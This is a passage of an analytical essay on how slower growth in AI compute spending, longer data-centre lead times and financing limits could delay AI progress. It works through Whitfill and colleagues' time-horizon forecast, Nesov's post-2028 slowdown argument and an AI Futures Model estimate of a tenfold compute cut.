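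It isn't obvious where the five years come from. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last project should take only 1.8 years longer than a project today. If that were the whole effect, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032. Edelman and Ho say the added lead times "accumulate" but give no formula.

A reconstruction that comes close to their result assumes that OpenAI increases its compute in 2.2-fold steps, each of which would take one year at today's lead times. Each later step takes longer because OpenAI has to wait for a bigger project before it can judge the results. This extra wait grows from zero to 1.8 years, an average of 0.9 years per step, and adds up to 4.9 years over 5.3 steps.

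| Compute stock | Years needed on the old trend | Years needed with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1 | 1.2 |
| $73 billion | 2 | 2.7 |
| $160 billion | 3 | 4.5 |
| $351 billion | 4 | 6.7 |
| $773 billion | 5 | 9.3 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 10.2 |

The total delay depends as much on the number of waits as on the length of each. Elsewhere in the essay, Edelman and Ho imagine investors increasing compute tenfold at each step. That would mean only 1.8 waits before reaching a trillion dollars, and the same arithmetic gives a delay of 1.7 years. For the delay to be five years, investors would have to stop and reconsider after roughly every doubling.

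The delay also depends on investors waiting for one cluster to prove itself before they fund the next. A developer willing to order the next cluster before then can offset a longer lead time by ordering earlier. It would start the trillion-dollar project 1.8 years sooner and could still open it in 2030. The delay therefore comes mainly from the assumption that investors wait, and construction times only determine how long it is.

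The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end, Edelman and Ho say lead times might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their main estimate is a year. The reconstruction gives a delay of 3.2 years and a trillion-dollar cluster in early 2034 if lead times rise by eight months per tenfold increase, or a delay of 1.6 years and a cluster in 2032 if they rise by four.

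### Have investors waited?

Spending in 2026 has grown faster than in the example. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, whereas the reconstruction would have predicted about a doubling. Higher chip prices account for some of the difference.

But this result is weak evidence against longer lead times. The predicted slowdown in the first year is small, from 2.2-fold to about twofold growth, so most of the error comes from the starting growth rate. At threefold growth, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in 2029 without longer lead times and in late 2032 with them, a delay of about three and a half years.

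Anthropic's financing of its expansion is better evidence, because it shows what lenders knew when they committed their money. The company announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and found that lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply and without waiting to see whether the previous generation of data centres succeeded.

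About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres, and Google is supporting the rent payments.

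The lenders will release the chip money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The stages follow the delivery of equipment, which serves as collateral, and don't depend on what the last batch of chips earned, so this isn't stepwise investment. The lenders are still uncertain about AI revenue, but they have passed much of that risk to Broadcom and Google, which accept it because they profit when Anthropic uses more chips.

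Other deals are less binding. In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, but up to $20 billion of that depends on milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus data centres runs until May 2029 and is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. A multi-year deal may therefore commit the parties to much less than its headline value.

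Investors can also learn about returns without waiting for a new data centre to open. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and lenders could follow the increase month by month. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that their argument weakens if investors have other ways to judge returns. The argument could become stronger again if revenue growth slows, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* predicts it will once AI companies approach the size of the largest firms in the world.

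### How much more can investors pay?

For a trillion-dollar project, the amount of money available could matter more than investors' patience. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so a trillion dollars would buy about 26 gigawatts. OpenAI has committed to deploying about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* (Duprey, 2026). At the same price, that would cost about $460 billion, nearly half of the trillion, and OpenAI has other suppliers too.

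The companies that own most of the data centres already spend nearly all the cash their operations generate. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Smaller cloud companies are under more financial strain. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost $709 million in one quarter.

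The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in the AI build-out, citing projections that data centres could require nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic suggests otherwise, but it covers one unusually fast-growing company over a short period. Both could be right at different times. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual compute growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

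### Are build times getting longer?

The best-known counterexample is the first phase of Colossus, which had over 100,000 H100s. xAI first tried to get the compute for Grok 3 through Oracle's cloud, then built its own data centre in 122 days. A project of that size usually takes one to two years. Edelman and Ho accept that money and urgency can shorten lead times, but they don't know by how much, and one exceptional project isn't enough to tell. Building a data centre quickly also doesn't shorten the wait for a new chip plant.

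Much larger sites have also gone up quickly. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. That is about the usual time for a project like the first phase of Colossus, which needed less than a third of the power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites Epoch AI follows, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. These figures leave out the time developers spend securing land, power and permits, because Epoch AI starts counting when construction begins.

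The record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). That is almost a ninefold increase. Several companies held the record in turn, including Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon with Anthropic. Companies can start building bigger sites before their rivals' sites open, so the record can keep rising steadily even if each site takes longer to build.

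Developers also open large sites in phases. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites in Anthropic's plan, the tenant starts paying rent on each building when it is finished. The first building can produce revenue and evidence about returns while the others are still being built. This shortens the wait that matters in Edelman and Ho's argument. Their estimates already allow for phases, but they point out that a developer may want to learn from the first building before starting the next.

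Some projects remain slow to build. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. Local opposition could add to such delays. In the November 2026 midterm elections, American voters approved around 40 measures that restrict or ban new data centres, according to *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* in The Standard. One technology analyst expects that a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 planned American data centres will never open. Developers may find other sites, as Altman suggests, but they would have to obtain land and permits again.

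### Duplicate orders

Suppliers are taking orders far in advance. Duprey reports that Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has sold nearly all of its 2027 output and is booking orders for 2028. Buyers who order this early do so before they have the results of their previous step.

Some of the demand may not be real, however. At an event on 16 November 2026, Altman warned that many chipmakers expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, and are all making plans with the same suppliers. *'Heroes have flaws'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman called the data centre build-out itself solid. Suppose OpenAI needs chips for two gigawatts and three chipmakers each hope to supply them. If each reserves enough memory and packaging for the full amount, suppliers will prepare for six gigawatts. Altman has an interest here, since OpenAI buys chips and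 benefits when chipmakers compete, but he also knows better than most people how many chips his company intends to buy.

Duplicate orders make queues look longer than they are. When chipmakers cancel them, real customers can get their chips sooner, and the shortage may ease faster than suppliers expect. But suppliers who have lost money on unwanted capacity may then be slower to expand again. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the factories that make turbines, transformers and other equipment for data centres have to earn back their cost over decades, so at normal profit margins they are worth building only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Even if lenders stop waiting for evidence of lasting demand, the owners of these factories may still insist on it.

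### Moving existing chips to training

Slower growth in a developer's total compute doesn't immediately slow the growth of its largest training runs. Edelman and Ho think frontier laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

The shift need not be large at first. If spending on compute grows 2.2-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, total compute grows 3.3-fold a year. To keep training runs growing fivefold a year, a developer has to increase the share of its chips used for them by about half each year. OpenAI's final training runs made up 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. Two years of such increases would raise that to about 22%, roughly the share at MiniMax.

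In principle, OpenAI could continue for more than five years before final training runs took up all of its R&D compute. Long before then, it would have too few chips left for the experiments that show which runs are worth doing.

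## A forecast of AI delays from OpenAI's own spending plan

Slower growth in compute can delay AI progress both directly and by leaving developers with fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, accounted for both effects and used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 to estimate when AI systems would manage software tasks that take a person a week or a month. For one of these milestones, the estimated date was seven years later than past trends suggest.

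The forecast measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

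### Two equations

The first equation links the time horizon to training:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues assume only that it is smooth.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on how research produces ideas:

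dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the yearly improvement in A, with time t in years, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that goes into experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. With λ = 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the experimental compute to improve its algorithms twice as fast. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Both are greater than zero. Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β clearer:

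growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The better the algorithms already are, the more experiments it takes to improve them by another percent. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### Why time horizons slow in proportion to compute

A growth rate here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

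Suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Effective compute is A times C, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The growth of A depends on the ratio E^λ / A^β. If the top of this ratio grows faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster, which makes the bottom catch up. If the bottom grows faster, algorithms slow down until the top catches up. The ratio therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which means that λ × growth of E = β × growth of A, or

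growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at the current rate of compute growth, half of any imbalance disappears within months. A sudden cut in compute, however, would upset the balance all at once.

Now suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

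The exponents λ and β are constants, but γ could change as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it hasn't, because time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute have both grown at steady rates since about 2018, and under the equation this is possible only if γ is steady too. If γ stays steady, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so they need only the past ratio of the two growth rates to make a forecast.

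Their estimates of γ (0.454) and λ/β (0.95, from separate work on OpenAI) allow a worked example.

| Growth per year | Before | After compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute | 14.9-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |

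Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years in the first column and a little over eight in the second. The wait doubles because algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. In the earlier calculation, methods kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, so the same slowdown lengthened waits by only 39%.

### A test on two families of models

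If γ is steady, then among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line, with the same slope in every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. For Llama they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. They also estimated time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

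Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so the amount of data per parameter fell as the models grew. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained an equally good predictor of text, which raised the R² to 0.949. With the resulting γ of 0.454, ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if methods stay the same.

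The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation, so it doesn't show that algorithms improve more slowly when experimental compute grows more slowly. About half of the slowdown in the worked example comes from that assumption.

The flattening affects the forecast more than its size in the plot suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve with diminishing returns, the R² rose to 0.972 and the forecast delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last, and OpenAI would have to accumulate the extra compute while its compute was growing slowly.

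The equations also imply that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the usual estimate of threefold, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its non-profit's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years up to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, then more slowly.

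| Milestone | Delay relative to the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due that day still arrives on time. One due at the start of 2029 needs another year of progress at the old pace, which now takes three years, so it arrives two years late. One due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late. The 80% time horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, so it is delayed more. The gap between the two is about a year on the long-run trend, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. With a further three years of delay, the gap becomes about four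 years.

The delays of two, four and seven years also imply a fall to roughly a third. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, a third of that rate on a logarithmic scale would be 1.6-fold a year, barely more than the 1.49-fold that cheaper computing provides without extra spending. The forecast therefore roughly describes what would happen if OpenAI's research budget stopped growing.

Even a one-month horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a month-long task to a new employee's first project, and METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

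### Is compute the only thing research needs?

Whitfill and colleagues include experiments but not researchers in the second equation, partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly because they find it plausible that compute limits research more than labour does. OpenAI's spending is consistent with experiments needing a lot of compute, since final training runs took only about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on R&D compute in 2024. But a company can spend heavily on experiments and still be short of good ideas for them.

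In an extension, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with a mixture of experimental compute and human labour, with labour given about two thirds of the weight, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than compute, so most of the past growth in research inputs came from compute despite its smaller weight. If a company short of money for chips also hired more slowly, the reduction would be closer to 50%.

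AI systems that do research would change this result, because they could make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. If AI agents increased OpenAI's effective research labour fivefold a year, and continued to do so when compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, time-horizon growth would fall by about a third under the same formula. But it would fall from a higher starting rate, so it would end up only 9% slower than it was with human researchers and fourfold compute growth.

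If labour matters enough, AI systems could find better algorithms that make them better researchers, and this feedback loop could accelerate progress without more chips. People in the field call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't happen, and say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives reasons to think it won't begin. Software research needs experimental compute and data as well as thinking, and many important improvements work only at large scale, where they are expensive to test. Erdil nevertheless calls these arguments "not very strong" and puts about a 10% chance on algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few months within the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubles. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* warns against extending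 the trend much past one work-month, because AI may by then be automating large parts of AI research. The model is therefore most likely to fail near the milestones with the longest delays.

The forecast also depends on the assumption that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute. A developer can move chips from experiments to training, as Edelman and Ho expect. If training compute started at a tenth of the total and grew fivefold a year while R&D compute grew 3.3-fold, the equations would give about 16% faster growth in the time horizon than with fixed shares, for as long as the shift lasted.

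Finally, the forecast uses OpenAI's plan to represent the whole field. Whitfill and colleagues chose the company because it has the most data on both compute and time horizons. But whichever developer is ahead sets the record time horizon. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic did not, the record could keep rising at its old pace, at least until Anthropic met the same limits.

### OpenAI's larger plans

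OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times since the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues used a projection of $350 billion in computing costs. According to Gill (2025), in *OpenAI Plans Additional $100 Billion In Server Spending To Ease Compute Crunch*, that sum covered server rentals through 2030, and OpenAI was already preparing to add $100 billion to it. Reported totals depend heavily on what they include. Earlier in the same month as Gill's article, Fortune (2025) gave computing costs of just over $150 billion for 2025 through 2030. OpenAI later spoke of more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, then told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) put the plan at around $750 billion. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn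 for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, who cautions that this figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out.

$856 billion is 2.4 times $350 billion. If OpenAI had 2.4 times as much research compute in every year from 2028 on, and that compute grew 1.6-fold a year, OpenAI would reach each later level of compute ln(2.4)/ln(1.6) = 1.9 years sooner. The date for one-month tasks at 50% success would move from 2033 to about 2031, removing roughly half of the delay. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the extra money will pay for serving customers and some for higher prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations.

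But a larger total doesn't prevent a slowdown, because the growth rate depends on how spending changes from year to year. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's plan from early 2026 put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Digital Today cites documents from about the same time in which OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for research in 2028. If the two reports count the same things, about $222 billion remains for 2029 and 2030, an average of $111 billion a year. Spending would roughly double in 2027 and again in 2028, then stop growing. With flat spending, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and on the old seven-month trend the time horizon would double about every 24 months. Spending could flatten less under the July plan if most of the additional money falls in the last two years.

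One reason to distrust the last years of these plans is that a company raising money has to show investors a year in which it stops losing it, and the simplest way to do that on paper is to let revenue grow faster than costs towards the end. OpenAI's three successive plans in The Decoder's article all reach positive cash flow in 2029 or 2030. When 2028 was three years away, OpenAI expected to burn $11 billion that year. Two revisions later, it expected to burn $85 billion. The levelling off after 2028 may therefore partly reflect how companies write forecasts, and OpenAI could postpone it again.

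Whether OpenAI can follow its spending plan depends on revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the July presentation assumes that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even with that growth, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. If revenue falls short, the slowdown could come earlier than planned.

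### Time horizons have grown faster than compute

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time, but time horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. At 89 days, the time horizon grows about 17-fold a year.

If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth should have sped up when time horizon growth did. Time horizons went from doubling every seven months to doubling every 89 days, a growth rate 2.4 times as high, so compute that used to grow fourfold a year should have grown about 28-fold. Even the older 109-day estimate requires about 15-fold growth. But OpenAI's computing power kept growing about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI cites an internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in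 2027, which implies slightly slower growth after 2025. If the number is 12, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold.

Measurement error could explain part of the difference. The revised doubling time is shorter because METR lowered its estimates for older models, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and raised them for recent ones, by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But the error would have to be far larger than the gap between 89 and 109 days to restore proportionality.

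Better methods are a more likely explanation. With fourfold compute growth and a γ of 0.454, algorithms would have had to improve about 130-fold a year to produce the recent trend, which is well outside Whitfill and colleagues' interval. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, since their training favours the kind of work that METR measures. The second equation cannot represent such a jump, because in it algorithms improve smoothly as experimental compute grows. Alternatively, γ may have risen, so that each increase in effective compute now lengthens the time horizon more than it used to. Whitfill and colleagues note that in this case their delays are too long.

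The model could still be right about longer periods. If reasoning training gave a one-off boost, growth in the time horizon should fall back towards the pace of compute. The faster growth has lasted only two years, while the original trend covers six or seven. But the forecast dates depend heavily on which pace continues. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching a working month would take five more doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would get there in late 2028, close to the trend forecast of 2029. At 89 days per doubling, it would get there in early 2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear.

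Milestones after 2028 would still be delayed, but by less calendar time. If compute and time horizons keep the ratio they have had since 2024, time horizons would double about every ten months under flat spending, instead of every 24.

### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

Some months earlier, *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion about compute, based on the price of the largest training systems. The systems behind the leading models of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion, including buildings and power. The 2026 system for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips and costs $22–28 billion. Cost was therefore rising 2.35-fold a year, while computing power had risen 3.55-fold a year since 2022. If cost kept rising at that pace, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers just about plausible. A 2030 system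 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become much more capable by then.

Without further growth in spending, training systems would improve only through better price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. They would have become about 2,000 times more powerful in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 3.7 times as long, 22 years, until 2050.

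In the discussion below the essay, Nesov and a reader settled on a milder forecast. The reader multiplied 1.3-fold yearly growth in chip production by a 1.2-fold gain in chip efficiency. Nesov multiplied 1.1-fold growth in spending by the 1.4-fold gain in price-performance. Both found that compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year, which is three times slower than before and brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to 2045. If compute growth slows by a factor of three to four, the seven-month doubling time in Whitfill and colleagues' model lengthens to 21 to 28 months.

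OpenAI's spending plan provides a rough check on Nesov's prices. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 100,000 H100s costs $1.75 billion a year, or about 40% of what the system cost to build. At the same ratio, the $140 billion system of 2028 would rent for about $55 billion a year, within a research budget of $121 billion. The $770 billion system of 2030 would rent for about $300 billion a year, nearly three times what the early-2026 plan seems to leave for each of 2029 and 2030. So the plan has room for the 2028 system, which Nesov thought plausible, but not for the 2030 one. This argument is not fully independent of Nesov's, though, since both rest on the judgement that AI revenue won't grow fast enough to pay for the 2030 system.

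Other readers pointed out that chip prices include large profit margins, and that buyers would get more compute for the same money if competition removed them. Nesov calculates that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. Readers also noted that chip makers pay for research out of their sales, so chips might improve more slowly if spending on them levelled off, which could lengthen the delays. Nesov adds that developers will run short of new text to train on at about the same time, which would make additional compute less useful. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, γ would fall and the delays would lengthen, as they did in the version with diminishing returns. Nesov doesn't particularly expect the whole scenario to happen, because AI may become capable enough before 2028 to justify the larger budgets.

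One commenter expects AI progress to trail compute by two or three years, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger training systems and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they already have. This is a low-confidence guess, and it conflicts with Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the adjustment happens within months. If the guess is right and compute growth falls sharply by 2029, the slowdown in AI progress would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

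## What a tenfold cut in research computing would do

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. This result describes a gradual change and doesn't show what happens when a developer suddenly loses most of its chips. In 2026, forecasters used the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI takes over AI research, to estimate that effect. They estimated that if a company's R&D compute fell tenfold and stayed there, its progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

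This is six times slower than progress at a company whose compute also stops growing but stays at its full level. If that company needs one year to get from one level of capability to another, the company with a tenth of the compute needs about six. The sixfold figure doesn't measure the slowdown relative to present trends, under which compute keeps rising.

The freeze makes the cut much more damaging than a tenfold rise in chip prices, because the developer never regains the lost compute. After a price rise, the developer keeps buying chips and eventually regains what it lost. The delay formula puts that delay at 20 months, assuming fourfold annual growth.

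### What the model simulates

The AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model follows one leading AI company through a series of milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. Later ones include an AI that matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

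In the model, the company uses compute to train its best AI system, run experiments and run AI agents that do research. The estimate cuts compute for all three tenfold. As AI takes over the coding, compute for experiments becomes the main constraint, because more programmers don't help a company that has no free chips to test their work on.

### Why past training needs separate treatment

*GATE* and the standard version of the AI Futures Model calculate effective compute by applying today's efficiency to all the training a company has ever done. This causes problems when compute falls suddenly, because training is measured as an amount per year, while capability depends on the total built up over time.

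Suppose a company has done 100 units of training at an efficiency of 1. It then finds a method that doubles efficiency, but in the same year its training budget falls from 100 units to 10. Its effective compute at the end of the year depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all training tenfold, including past training | 20 × 2 | 40 |
| Apply the new method to all training, including past training | 110 × 2 | 220 |
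| Count each year's training at that year's efficiency | 100 × 1 + 10 × 2 | 120 |

Cutting the whole stock overstates the damage, because the company still has its best model and can keep training it, so its effective compute can't drop from 100 to 40. Applying the new method to the whole stock understates it, because a better method doesn't improve training that finished before anyone discovered the method. The forecasters estimate that, counted this way, a tenfold cut would slow progress by only about half.

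They therefore changed the model to count each year's training at that year's efficiency. In the example, the company gains 20 units of effective compute in the year of the cut, compared with the 200 it would have gained with its full budget.

### Where the factor of six comes from

The change can be written as an equation:

E′ = T × S

E is effective compute, T is the compute that goes into training each year, and S is algorithmic efficiency. The effective compute added each year, E′, is T × S, so the growth rate of effective compute is E′ / E = T × S / E.

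For algorithms, the model uses the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues, with b in place of β and e in place of λ:

growth rate of S = R / S^b

Research effort, R, depends on experimental compute raised to the power e, so a tenfold cut in that compute reduces R by a factor of 10^e. With b = 0.8, doubling efficiency makes the next percentage gain about 1.7 times as hard.

Once T stops growing, only better algorithms can increase the amount that training adds each year. The growth rate of effective compute then settles in a fixed proportion to the growth rate of S. The ratio T × S / E rises when T × S grows faster than E and falls when it grows more slowly.

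We now compare the two companies at the same effective compute, which the company with fewer chips reaches much later. We call the slowdown N.

1. Effective compute grows N times more slowly at the company with fewer chips, so its T × S / E is N times smaller. Its T is ten times smaller and E is the same at both companies, so its S must be 10/N times larger. It has made up for some of the missing hardware with better algorithms.
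2. Its algorithms also improve N times more slowly. Research effort is 10^e times smaller, and its better algorithms make further gains (10/N)^b times harder. Together these give N = 10^e × (10/N)^b.
3. Solving for N gives

N = 10^((e+b)/(1+b))

If, for example, e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4/1.8 = 0.78 and N is about 6. Research effort falls fourfold. By the time the company reaches a given capability, its algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as those of the company with all its chips, which makes further improvements 1.5 times as hard to find. Multiplying four by 1.5 gives the value of N, six.

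If b is very large, algorithms hardly improve any further, and progress slows by the full factor of 10. If b is close to zero, better algorithms don't make the next ones harder to find, and N is just the loss of research effort, 10^e. For e = 0.6, that is a factor of four. Other illustrative values fall in between:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| e = 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
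| e = 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The formula assumes that AI researchers at both companies are equally good when effective compute is equal, and differ only in how much compute they have to work with. This is an approximation, but it matches the simulations fairly well. With the forecasters' median settings, N is between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI is at the time of the cut.

Because N hardly depends on capability, a cut slows progress by about the same factor at every stage. If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, they continue to do so, but six times more slowly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar result from a different model, in which self-improvement is self-reinforcing when each gain in research ability raises later productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. Changing the amount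 of compute changes the speed of both effects equally. But Burtsev allows that a shortage of experimental capacity can also reduce how much of each gain reaches the next system, in which case a deep enough cut might stop the feedback.

### Why the first years are the slowest

Right after the cut, progress is ten times slower because training compute has fallen tenfold while efficiency and the accumulated stock have not changed. In the example with e = 0.6, however, algorithms improve only four times more slowly. They gradually make up for some of the missing hardware, and the slowdown eases from tenfold towards sixfold.

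It's possible to calculate how long this takes in a simple case. Suppose that before the cut, training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, and that AI contributes nothing to research afterwards. With e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the equations give these waits:

| Increase in effective compute | Compute frozen at full level | Compute cut tenfold, then frozen | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
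| 2-fold | 4 months | 2.9 years | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 12 years | 7.0 |
| 100-fold | 6.8 years | 43 years | 6.3 |

The waits are too long to be realistic, since AI already does some of the research. But the last column shows that a company's slowdown could stay above the long-run figure for more than a decade. A cut that lasted only a year or two would slow progress nearly tenfold while it lasted.

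The size of the slowdown also depends on when the cut happens. For a cut two years before coding is automated, the forecasters get a slowdown factor of about five, probably because research at that stage still depends heavily on people, so losing chips slows it less. In their model, ten times as much experimental compute currently gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, which corresponds to e = 0.4. Once AI can write all the code a company needs, chips become the main constraint and e approaches 0.65. With b = 0.8, the formula gives a slowdown of 4.6 for e = 0.4 and 6.4 for e = 0.65.

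### Stopping growth without a cut

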